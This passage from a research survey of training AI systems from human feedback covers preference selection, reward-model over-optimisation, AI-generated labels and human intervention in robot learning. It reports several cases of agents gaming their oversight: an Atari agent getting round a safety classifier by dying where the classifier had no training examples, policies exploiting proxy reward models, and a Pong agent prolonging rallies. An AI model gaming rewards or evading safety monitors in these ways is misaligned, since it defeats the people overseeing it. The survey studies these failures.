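- In *online* training, the algorithm adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, so nearly every comparison is between answers that the current policy would give.
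- *Information-directed exploration* is online training in which the algorithm also estimates how uncertain the reward model is, and uses the estimate to decide which answers to compare.

Online training has a known flaw: the policy improves for a while and then collapses. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant. For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability $p$ that answer $y$ would beat the other. The algorithm then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

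$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

and does the same for the other answer with $1-p$ in place of $p$. (A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions.) If $p = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the better answer gets a push of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. If $\epsilon = 0.05$, the pushes are +0.35 and −0.25.

Asghari and colleagues call $\epsilon$ an *affirmative nudge*. With it, performance no longer collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or returning to a version saved before the collapse gave worse results. They don't explain why the nudge works. One possibility is that when training makes a sampled answer less likely, other answers have to become more likely, including nonsense that the reward model has never scored. A net upward push would keep the probability on answers the policy actually gives.

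The uncertainty estimate comes from 100 small networks attached to the reward model. Each combines a fixed random part with a trained part, so their predictions differ at first and converge only where the collected choices provide enough evidence. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs, and the simulator judges the pair for which the 100 predicted probabilities vary most.

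Choosing the pair with the most variation in predictions is different from choosing the pair whose answers are most evenly matched. If all 100 networks predict 50%, they all rate the two answers as equally good, and another choice would add little information. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, a choice is evidence about which half is wrong. For one prompt, which asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative, predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

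Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of offline training with 200,000. The team reports that earlier methods of active selection had reduced the number of choices needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

The paper's better-known figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. It says that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with offline training. The team fitted each method's win rate against the original model with the curve

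$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of choices, and then extended both curves. With 200,000 training prompts, the offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond the data. The result is also very sensitive to the exponent $b$. For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If it were 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold.

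The tenfold gain was measured only by the simulator's standard. The same Gemini-based model supplied the training choices, helped the team pick the best version of the offline policy, and judged the final answers to 1,000 new prompts. If the simulator has a bias, such as towards a certain layout, a policy that learns the bias scores higher, and a more efficient algorithm may simply learn it sooner. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the models it trains, so its choices are more complex than those models' own behaviour. However, its choices also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the learner's reward model assumes, and reflect a single set of preferences. A test with real raters could therefore show a much smaller gain. Other teams would also struggle to check the result because the paper deliberately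 omits details needed to reproduce it.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Other experiments support choosing comparisons actively, though the size of the benefit varies. On the four-legged robot in B-Pref, picking the clips the reward model was most uncertain about worked better than picking at random, but picking clips for variety did not. The equal teacher declared more ties on the uncertain clips, but the agent still learned more from them. Collecting more of the feedback early or late in training made little difference on most tasks.

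Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that seeking out uncertain answers can also fail, at least for a type of algorithm that favours answers whose reward might be high. Suppose answer A is worth 1 and answers B and C are worth 0, but the algorithm doesn't know this. It measures its uncertainty relative to A, so B and C both look promising and the policy gives almost nothing else. Raters then keep comparing B with C, which doesn't show whether either is better than A. If the highest possible reward is ten times the KL coefficient, at least 16% of runs stay stuck for about 11,000 rounds.

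Li and Yan compare an answer from the current policy with one from the version just before it, rather than with one from the original model. If the original model's answers are poor, the new answer nearly always wins, and the choices don't show which of several new answers is best. Li and Yan's guarantee covers a fixed list of answers to a single question, which is much simpler than training a language model.

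Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a rule from the statistical design of experiments. They describe each comparison by a vector $x$, the difference between the features of its two options, and keep the matrix

$$V = \lambda I + \sum x x^\top$$

The larger the determinant of $V$, the smaller the region in which the rater's true preferences could lie. Suppose answers differ only in length and correctness, $V$ starts as the identity matrix, and the rater has compared two answers that differ only by one unit of length. The determinant is then 2. A second such comparison would raise it to 3, but comparing two answers that differ only by one unit of correctness would raise it to 4, so the algorithm chooses the correctness comparison.

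The algorithm collects pairs in batches so that several people can judge them at once. It stops requesting judgements once the determinant is as large as it would be if somebody had judged every pair in the batch. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version performed best of three and needed significantly fewer comparisons. The preferences came from the task's reward function, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say the next step is to test the algorithm with human feedback and on harder tasks.

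In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar matrix to language models. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus to DPO's training objective for answers that earlier comparisons cover poorly. After three rounds of training on a reward model's choices, DEPO had a win rate of 74.1% on new prompts, compared with 72.5% for plain DPO. The reward model that supplied the training labels also judged this test, so it has the same weakness as the Gemma experiment. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a different judge, DEPO scored 41.6 and DPO 36.1, which suggests the gain is more than a better fit to one simulated rater.

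In a programming experiment, Zhang and colleagues labelled pairs of programs by running them. With DEPO, the model solved 18.8% of medium problems, compared with 14.5% with DPO, but the gap was smaller on hard problems, at 9.7% and 8.7%. Because tests determined the labels, the result doesn't depend on how well a model imitates people, but it is weak evidence about tasks where people's preferences are the only standard.

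### Over-optimisation: when a rising score makes answers worse

However a team chooses its comparisons, the policy trains against a reward model that only approximates the rater. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how long that training continues to help. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, stood in for the human rater. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the gold score during training.

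The proxy's score went on rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation. It happened both with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score roughly follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

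Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast the policy improves at first and $\beta$ how fast the gain wears off. (This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient.) For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than before optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

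Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy would then be expected to score 1 point above average on the gold model, which is still a gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

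More labels reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and beyond that all of them improved with more data. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

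Their formula also suggests that a team should spread its labels over training. If it collects fresh comparisons and fits a new reward model in each of $k$ rounds, the gold score should rise by an extra $\beta d \log k$, provided $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds. This is consistent with the advantage of online training for Gemma. But fresh labels alone were not enough, because those online runs still collapsed without the nudge.

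In this experiment, the gold model's choices are right by definition. Real raters may choose an answer that only looks correct, so a policy that fits their labels too well can also drift away from what people want. Gao and colleagues could not measure that error. They warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may match a gold model's choices more closely than it would match people's.

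Later work found the same rise and fall in performance with other methods, and only partial remedies. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, observed it in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Performance sometimes began to fall before the policy had finished one pass through its training data. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several proxy reward models and used the lowest score for each answer, which practically eliminated the fall in best-of-n sampling. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but do not eliminate it, because all the proxies can make the same mistake.

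*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A team therefore can't use their formulas to work out how far it can safely train with a given number of comparisons.

### AI labels in place of human ones

A program that simulates human raters in an experiment can also replace them in training a model for real use. Its judgements then shape that model, so its errors affect the model's users.

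In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a language model instead of human raters to judge harmlessness. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model applied them in two stages. In the first, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one principle and rewrote it, and the team trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second, a model read a principle and two answers and chose the one that fitted the principle better. The team used these choices in training a reward model for reinforcement learning.

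People still judged helpfulness, supplying about 135,000 comparisons, or roughly 43% of the total. The AI supplied the other 183,000 or so. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as more harmless than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it was less evasive when it declined a request.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), training reward models on AI labels with no human comparisons. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and preferred the policy trained on human labels to the same model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Because people judged the final answers, this is better evidence that AI labels can work than any score from a simulator. But the evidence comes from tasks that human evaluators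 can judge well, and an AI rater may be less reliable on subjects that need an expert.

A compromise is to send some comparisons to people and the rest to an AI. Miranda and colleagues (*Hybrid Preferences*, 2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with a given mix of human and AI labels, then used it to choose which comparisons people should judge. Reward models trained on the chosen mixes did 7–13% better on RewardBench, a test of reward models, than those trained on human or AI labels alone. Human judgements helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns, so sending people the hardest cases would not have been the best rule.

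In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels all the comparisons according to general instructions, and the system fits a reward model to those labels. The system then uses the reward model's scores on the same comparisons to find labels that are likely to be wrong. People correct these labels, and the process repeats. The method matched full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort.

A saving this large depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Suppose it mislabels 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons at random. A reward model fitted to the whole set learns mostly from the 8,000 correct labels, so its predictions will often differ from the wrong labels, and people will check those comparisons. But if the AI made all 2,000 mistakes by choosing the longer answer when the shorter one was better, the reward model may learn to favour length. Its predictions would then match the wrong labels, and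 nobody would check them. A team can guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the comparisons that look correct.

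## Experiments with people who correct a learning agent

A program that imitates human judgement can also take over the job of stopping an agent before it does damage, though even one mistake in this job may be unacceptable. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this in three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

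For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic move, he replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions, then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing a single catastrophe, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. An agent that received large penalties but was free to make any move never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because it kept forgetting to avoid them. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%, so it had to repeat the mistake to relearn to avoid it.

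Road Runner went less well. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, which earns more points than struggling with the second. The Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the agent got round it by running along the top edge of the screen to the corner and waiting for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably seen nothing like this in training. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level. The final rate was 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision.

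Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person spends on each observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic moves the classifier has to see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such move. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Teaching the same simple rule with an agent that was already this careful would take 110 days of non-stop watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the estimate is at least a year.

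The better the agent behaves, the longer a person has to wait for examples of what it must not do. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early on, or calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. Their experiments also covered only catastrophes that one last-moment move could prevent. Such a move could stop a coding agent from deleting a database, but it couldn't prevent the trouble that a bad design decision causes weeks later.

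### Letting the person take the wheel

To block a move, a person only has to recognise that it is bad, but DAgger requires her to supply the right one, which is hard in a moving car. The driver can't feel the effect of her choices while the learner is steering, and the steering seems to lag if control keeps switching. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore made the method human-gated. The driver takes over when she thinks the car is in danger, steers it back to safety without interruption, and then returns control. The system adds only her actions during these recoveries to the training data.

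HG-DAgger was tested on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Each method started with 10,000 human actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or plain copying of the driver's actions. DAgger became unstable in later rounds as the learner's share of control grew, possibly because lag in the steering made the driver's labels worse.

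The researchers also tested the policies in a real car on a track with simulated obstacles. The policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger and copying policies each had one collision, and DAgger's left the road once while the copying policy left it six times. The reported rates imply that these two policies each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference between HG-DAgger and DAgger could easily be chance. Kelly and colleagues treat the road test only as a reason for further trials.

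The researchers also used the timing of the takeovers to estimate which situations were dangerous. The learner consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much their outputs differed each time the driver took over. They averaged the last quarter of these values to get a danger threshold. In simulation, the car had 12 times fewer collisions per metre when it started in situations below the threshold than in situations above it.

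### Letting the robot call for help

Human gating needs a person who watches all the time, which becomes impractical with several robots. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent-gated alternative, in which the robot calls a supervisor when a situation is novel or risky. A situation counts as novel if several copies of the robot's policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about what to do. It counts as risky if a learned estimate gives the robot a low chance of finishing the task. Novelty alone would miss some cases where the robot needs help, since it may be familiar with a narrow hole and still be bad at getting a peg into it.

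The supervisor sets a budget, for instance calls at 1% of time steps, and the program picks thresholds that only the most novel or risky 1% of past situations exceed. It returns control only when the robot's choice is close to the person's and the estimated risk is below a stricter limit. This makes interventions longer but less frequent, which matters because switching attention has a cost of its own. ThriftyDAgger's measure of the supervisor's burden includes it:

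$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

Here $C$ is the number of switches to human control, $I$ is the average number of actions the person takes each time, and $L$ is the number of time steps lost in switching over and back.

In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger had fewer interventions per successful training episode (0.88 against 1.49) but more human actions (43.6 against 20.3). By the formula, it burdens the person less only if each switch wastes more than about 38 time steps. The extra human actions are also extra training data, so better-timed requests for help may not be the only reason for its higher success rate. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human input. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and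 HG-DAgger in 10, too small a difference to show whether the timing helped.

A study with 10 participants provides stronger evidence for agent gating. Each participant supervised three simulated robots, which completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger needed both fewer interventions (7.9 against 10.6) and fewer human actions (179 against 198), so it placed less burden on people however much effort each switch of control takes. It also left participants time to play a card-matching game between calls, whereas with HG-DAgger they had to watch all three robots throughout. But the agent has to choose well when to call. SafeDAgger, an older agent-gated method, interrupted people 22 times, and the robots completed only 3.0 tasks.

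### Sharing supervisors among a fleet

With 100 robots and a few supervisors, somebody also has to decide which robot gets help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, measure how well a system does this by its return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1 + \text{total human time}}\right]$$

for $M$ supervisors and $N$ robots. Suppose 10 supervisors spend 5,000 time steps helping 100 robots, which earn a total reward of 50,000. The return is about 1. If twice as much help raised the reward to 80,000, the return would fall to 0.8, although each extra step of human time had earned 6 units of reward. The measure therefore favours systems that use little help, even where more would be worth paying for. It also leaves out the cost of switching, so one long intervention counts the same as many short ones of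 equal total length. Fleet-DAgger deals with switching separately, by setting a minimum length for each intervention.

The algorithm gives each robot a priority score and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Its best version gives top priority to stuck robots that need a reset, then to uncertain ones, then to those likely to get stuck. At the start of training, however, it leaves stuck robots idle, because a reset only returns one robot to work, while steering a robot by hand also produces training data that improves the whole fleet's policy. In simulations with 100 robots, this version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues also had two people supervise four real robot arms over the internet.

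Each robot's score depends on its own situation. Wang and colleagues' proof about purchasing agents, described earlier, suggests that such scores can't always give the best order. The model also assumes that all supervisors would act the same way, so it can't send a difficult case to the most skilled person.

### Copying the correction or penalising what came before it

Both HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger treat a correction as a demonstration to copy. Suppose a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies her learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning not to get so close. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that the decision to intervene can be more informative than the correction itself, because mistakes are often easier to notice than to correct.

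RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then searches for a policy that leads to as few interventions as possible. If it discounts future rewards by 1% per step, an action that leads to an intervention 50 steps later has a value of about −0.6, so the algorithm also penalises the earlier decisions that caused the intervention. The person's corrections stay in the data, but the algorithm does not assume they were good.

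In simulations, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best variant of DAgger, and its advantage was larger when the simulated expert was worse. Luo and colleagues also trained a real robot with a person intervening through a 3D mouse. The method needs no task reward, but it depends heavily on when people intervene. A robot that never provokes an intervention gets the highest possible score even if it doesn't finish the job, so it would learn to waste time if its supervisor tolerated harmless delays.

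### Using corrections as data for reinforcement learning

HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learns from a reward for completing the task and treats corrections as further experience. The algorithm learns to value corrections that lead to success, and the robot can drop a correction if it finds a better way. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes the system as storing corrections twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience.

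This gives corrections extra weight, because the algorithm draws half of every training batch from each store. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrated steps, 1,000 corrected ones and 9,000 that the robot chose itself. Corrections then make up half of the first store and a tenth of the second, so they make up 30% of the training batches, compared with 9% if all the steps were in a single pool.

The HIL-SERL team reported near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on tasks that included precise assembly and coordinating two arms. On average, the robots succeeded twice as often as those trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. A person still has to watch, decide when to step in and perform the correction. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learning agent for all three tasks and keeps the person as a backup, much as the Blocker took over from its human supervisor.

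Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, describes another weighting in its paper on the model $\pi^*_{0.6}$, *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company trained it on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections, with each action labelled as better than expected or not. A learned value estimate supplies most of the labels, but corrections are always labelled "better", on the assumption that experts correct well. In use, the model receives the "better" label as an input and produces actions of that kind. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These figures don't separate the effect of the corrections from that of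 the robot's own practice.

### Treating a correction as a comparison

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store both the person's action and the one the robot proposed. Training then moves the policy towards hers and away from the rejected one. The strength of this push varies with the situation. A network called the critic estimates each action's long-run value, $Q(s,a)$, and the target strength is

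$$\beta(s) = \sigma\big(Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{policy}})\big)$$

where $a_{\text{policy}}$ is what the policy would do now. As the policy catches up with the person, her old correction loses influence, though not all of it, since $\beta$ is still 0.5 when the two actions are equally good. In situations where nobody has intervened, training pushes $\beta$ towards zero.

Mo and colleagues trained a robot arm on three tasks with OHP-RL and five other methods, then tested it without human help. The table gives the success rates of four of the methods. SILRI uses reinforcement learning but also keeps the policy close to the person's corrections.

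| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

HIL-SERL had near-perfect results elsewhere but did far worse on the last two tasks, so results with such systems depend heavily on the task and the training budget. OHP-RL also needed fewer interventions as training went on. Its lead over SILRI on the sandbag task was negligible, but the gap was larger when the operator moved the arm only to somewhere safe, instead of close to the right path. SILRI's success then fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. Precise corrections seem to matter less if the policy doesn't have to imitate them. Corrections alone were not enough, though, since OHP-RL pressed the bell successfully only 34% of the time without the task reward.

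### When people actually step in

All these methods depend on when people intervene and how well they correct, but researchers usually develop them with simulated humans based on guesses about how people behave. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, as each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, some 40,000 of them under human control. To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and used its estimates of how good each situation and action was.

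RLIF's simulated supervisor intervenes when the robot's latest action is clearly worse than an expert's. The participants intervened differently. By the expert's estimates, the robot's actions just before an intervention were about as good as those at other times. But for every participant, the robot had made less progress over the steps preceding an intervention than it had at other times. People seem to give a robot some time and step in when it is making little progress.

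The instructions given to participants may account for part of this finding. The paper says participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the researchers told them to do this, the data partly show that people followed instructions.

The corrections were often poor. If the best action would have led to the goal in 10 steps, the average correction would have led there in about 32, and the average action in a prepared demonstration in about 19. In 30% of the interventions, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases. The interface may have contributed, since it offered just two camera views and no way to rotate the gripper. Some corrections may also have been reasonable steps in a strategy that the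 expert policy didn't use, such as grasping an object from the other side.

This is a problem for any method that assumes every correction is right, as $\pi^*_{0.6}$ does when it labels corrections favourably. Its corrections came from trained operators on real robots, though, and may have been much better.

### A simulated supervisor that watches progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues used the recordings to build a new simulated supervisor. It compares the value of the current situation with the value nine steps earlier. If the value has fallen by more than 0.158, the supervisor intervenes with a probability of about 60%; otherwise, the probability is lower. Its corrections come from a half-trained policy that succeeds 50–70% of the time. The researchers describe the rule as a response to stalled progress, but it responds mainly to setbacks, and a robot that stood still would not trigger it.

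The model still predicts individual interventions poorly. It identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predicted interventions matched a real one. The older rule, based on single bad actions, scored 45% and 11%.

For developing algorithms, it matters more whether methods rank in the same order under a simulated supervisor as under real people. Four participants supervised six methods on two tasks, in 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the methods by their final success. The progress-based model produced the same order, while the other two models, the older rule and random intervention, agreed less well. The older rule made HG-DAgger look better than it was with people, and random intervention did the same for HIL-SERL. A researcher who relied on either could have chosen the wrong method to develop further.

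Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely. But some positions in the ranking may have been close to arbitrary, because HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time allowed and two of the other methods were versions of Q-OIL. With only four people and two tasks, different results in a few runs could have changed the human ranking.

The model also had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to human data. They tried every window from 1 to 32 steps with a range of thresholds and kept the pair that best predicted interventions. They describe both the tuning and test data as held out, but do not make clear that the two were different. They used one setting for all participants and tasks, which limits how closely the model could fit any one of them. A convincing test would use people, tasks and methods that the model's designers had not seen.

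### Why Q-OIL needs two critics

Q-OIL treats corrections as hints about what to try, because they are useful but unreliable. It adds a small bonus $b$ to the reward for every step under human control, and the policy learns to prefer actions whose value, including the bonus, is high. An imitation term with a small weight also encourages the policy to follow the corrections.

With a single critic, this bonus would teach the robot to make mistakes. A critic estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. Suppose a robot can approach a peg properly, which has a value of 0.6, or jam the ring against it, which has a value of 0.3. After it jams the ring, a person takes over for 20 steps, each with a bonus of 0.025. If the critic's estimates include those bonuses, they add about 0.45 to the value of jamming the ring, after a discount of 1% per step.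 Jamming the ring then has a value of 0.75, which is higher than that of the proper approach.

Q-OIL avoids this with two critics, which learn from different targets:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the policy's choice there. The bonus $b$ is zero unless a person was in control. The policy follows the optimistic critic, $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but both critics use the task critic's estimate of future value, and the task critic never receives a bonus. In the example, each of the person's steps gains 0.025, while jamming the ring stays at 0.3.

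In simulation, success stayed stable with two critics for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but fell with one critic as the bonus grew. The bonus also fades without a schedule, because a robot that needs less help adds fewer corrected steps to its data.

### How much Q-OIL improved the robots

Q-OIL raised success by 10–50% over the alternatives in simulation and on a real robot arm, which learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. On the real arm it also needed almost 30% less human effort. Each test on these three tasks consisted of 10 to 20 attempts. One person supervised all the real-arm training on them, so the results are limited evidence of how the method would work with other supervisors.

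The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model that controls two robot arms. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts with Q-OIL, while the best alternative never succeeded. During training, the person intervened 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with the alternative. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the alternative in 3 of 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

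How much a team gains from Q-OIL probably depends on how well its supervisors correct the agent. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated corrections from a perfect expert, most methods soon reached a high success rate, and copying the corrections with HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest experts. A team whose operators correct well may therefore need only imitation, but it would have to measure the quality of their corrections to know.

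## Experiments with people who rate language models

Many answers from a language model can't be checked against a clear result, whereas researchers can check a supervisor's corrections to a robot by whether the peg goes into the hole. Developers therefore often rely on people both to produce the training data and to judge the trained model. A model that has learned to please raters will do well in that evaluation whether or not its answers are more correct. Researchers first used this training method on games and simulated robots, where they could check the results against a score.

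### 700 choices for a walking robot

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues hid each task's score from the agent and asked contractors to compare pairs of one- or two-second clips. Contractors could choose a clip, declare a tie or pass. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained against it, so the contractors kept seeing the agent's latest behaviour. Each choice took 3 to 5 seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

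The team collected 700 human choices for each of eight simulated robot tasks. The human choices usually worked slightly less well than 700 choices from a program that always picked the clip with the higher hidden score. They worked better on a four-legged robot, apparently because the team had told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

Training used 5,500 choices for each of the seven Atari games, and the results varied more. In the racing game Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than an ordinary reinforcement learner that could see the real score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, and a researcher made the choices for two of the robot tasks.

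The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task nobody had a formula for, using 900 choices in under an hour. The researchers made the choices and judged the result themselves.

The timing of the comparisons mattered a great deal. In one test, with a program as the rater, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept rallies going endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the team collected no comparisons of the agent's later behaviour to correct the model.

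Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them, mainly because people were more consistent when comparing. They also looked at how long clips should be. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so slightly longer clips gave more information for little extra effort. Beyond a certain length, the time per judgement grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the team chose the shortest clips in that range.

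### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

In an earlier project on summaries, the raters liked the model's output, but the researchers thought it was fairly poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore managed their raters much more closely. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often raters agreed with them. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

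"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) used 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train models with RLHF. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries.

Some of this gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for them by about 5 percentage points, but raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Raters also scored the summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the trained models did better on all three, most clearly on coverage. Accuracy here meant only that the post contained what the summary claimed, which raters could check by reading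 the post.

To find out what the reward model had learned, the researchers asked raters to improve summaries with the smallest possible changes. A second group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was therefore more biased towards length than the human raters were. This bias would have been hard to see in ordinary comparisons, because two separately written summaries differ in many ways.

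Experiments with real raters also showed the over-optimisation that later experiments measured with simulated raters. As training against an early reward model continued, people at first liked the summaries more and then less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with their choices.

This work took raters thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues could not put the same effort into collecting human-written summaries for a model to imitate, so their results don't show that raters' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

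### A small model preferred to a much larger one

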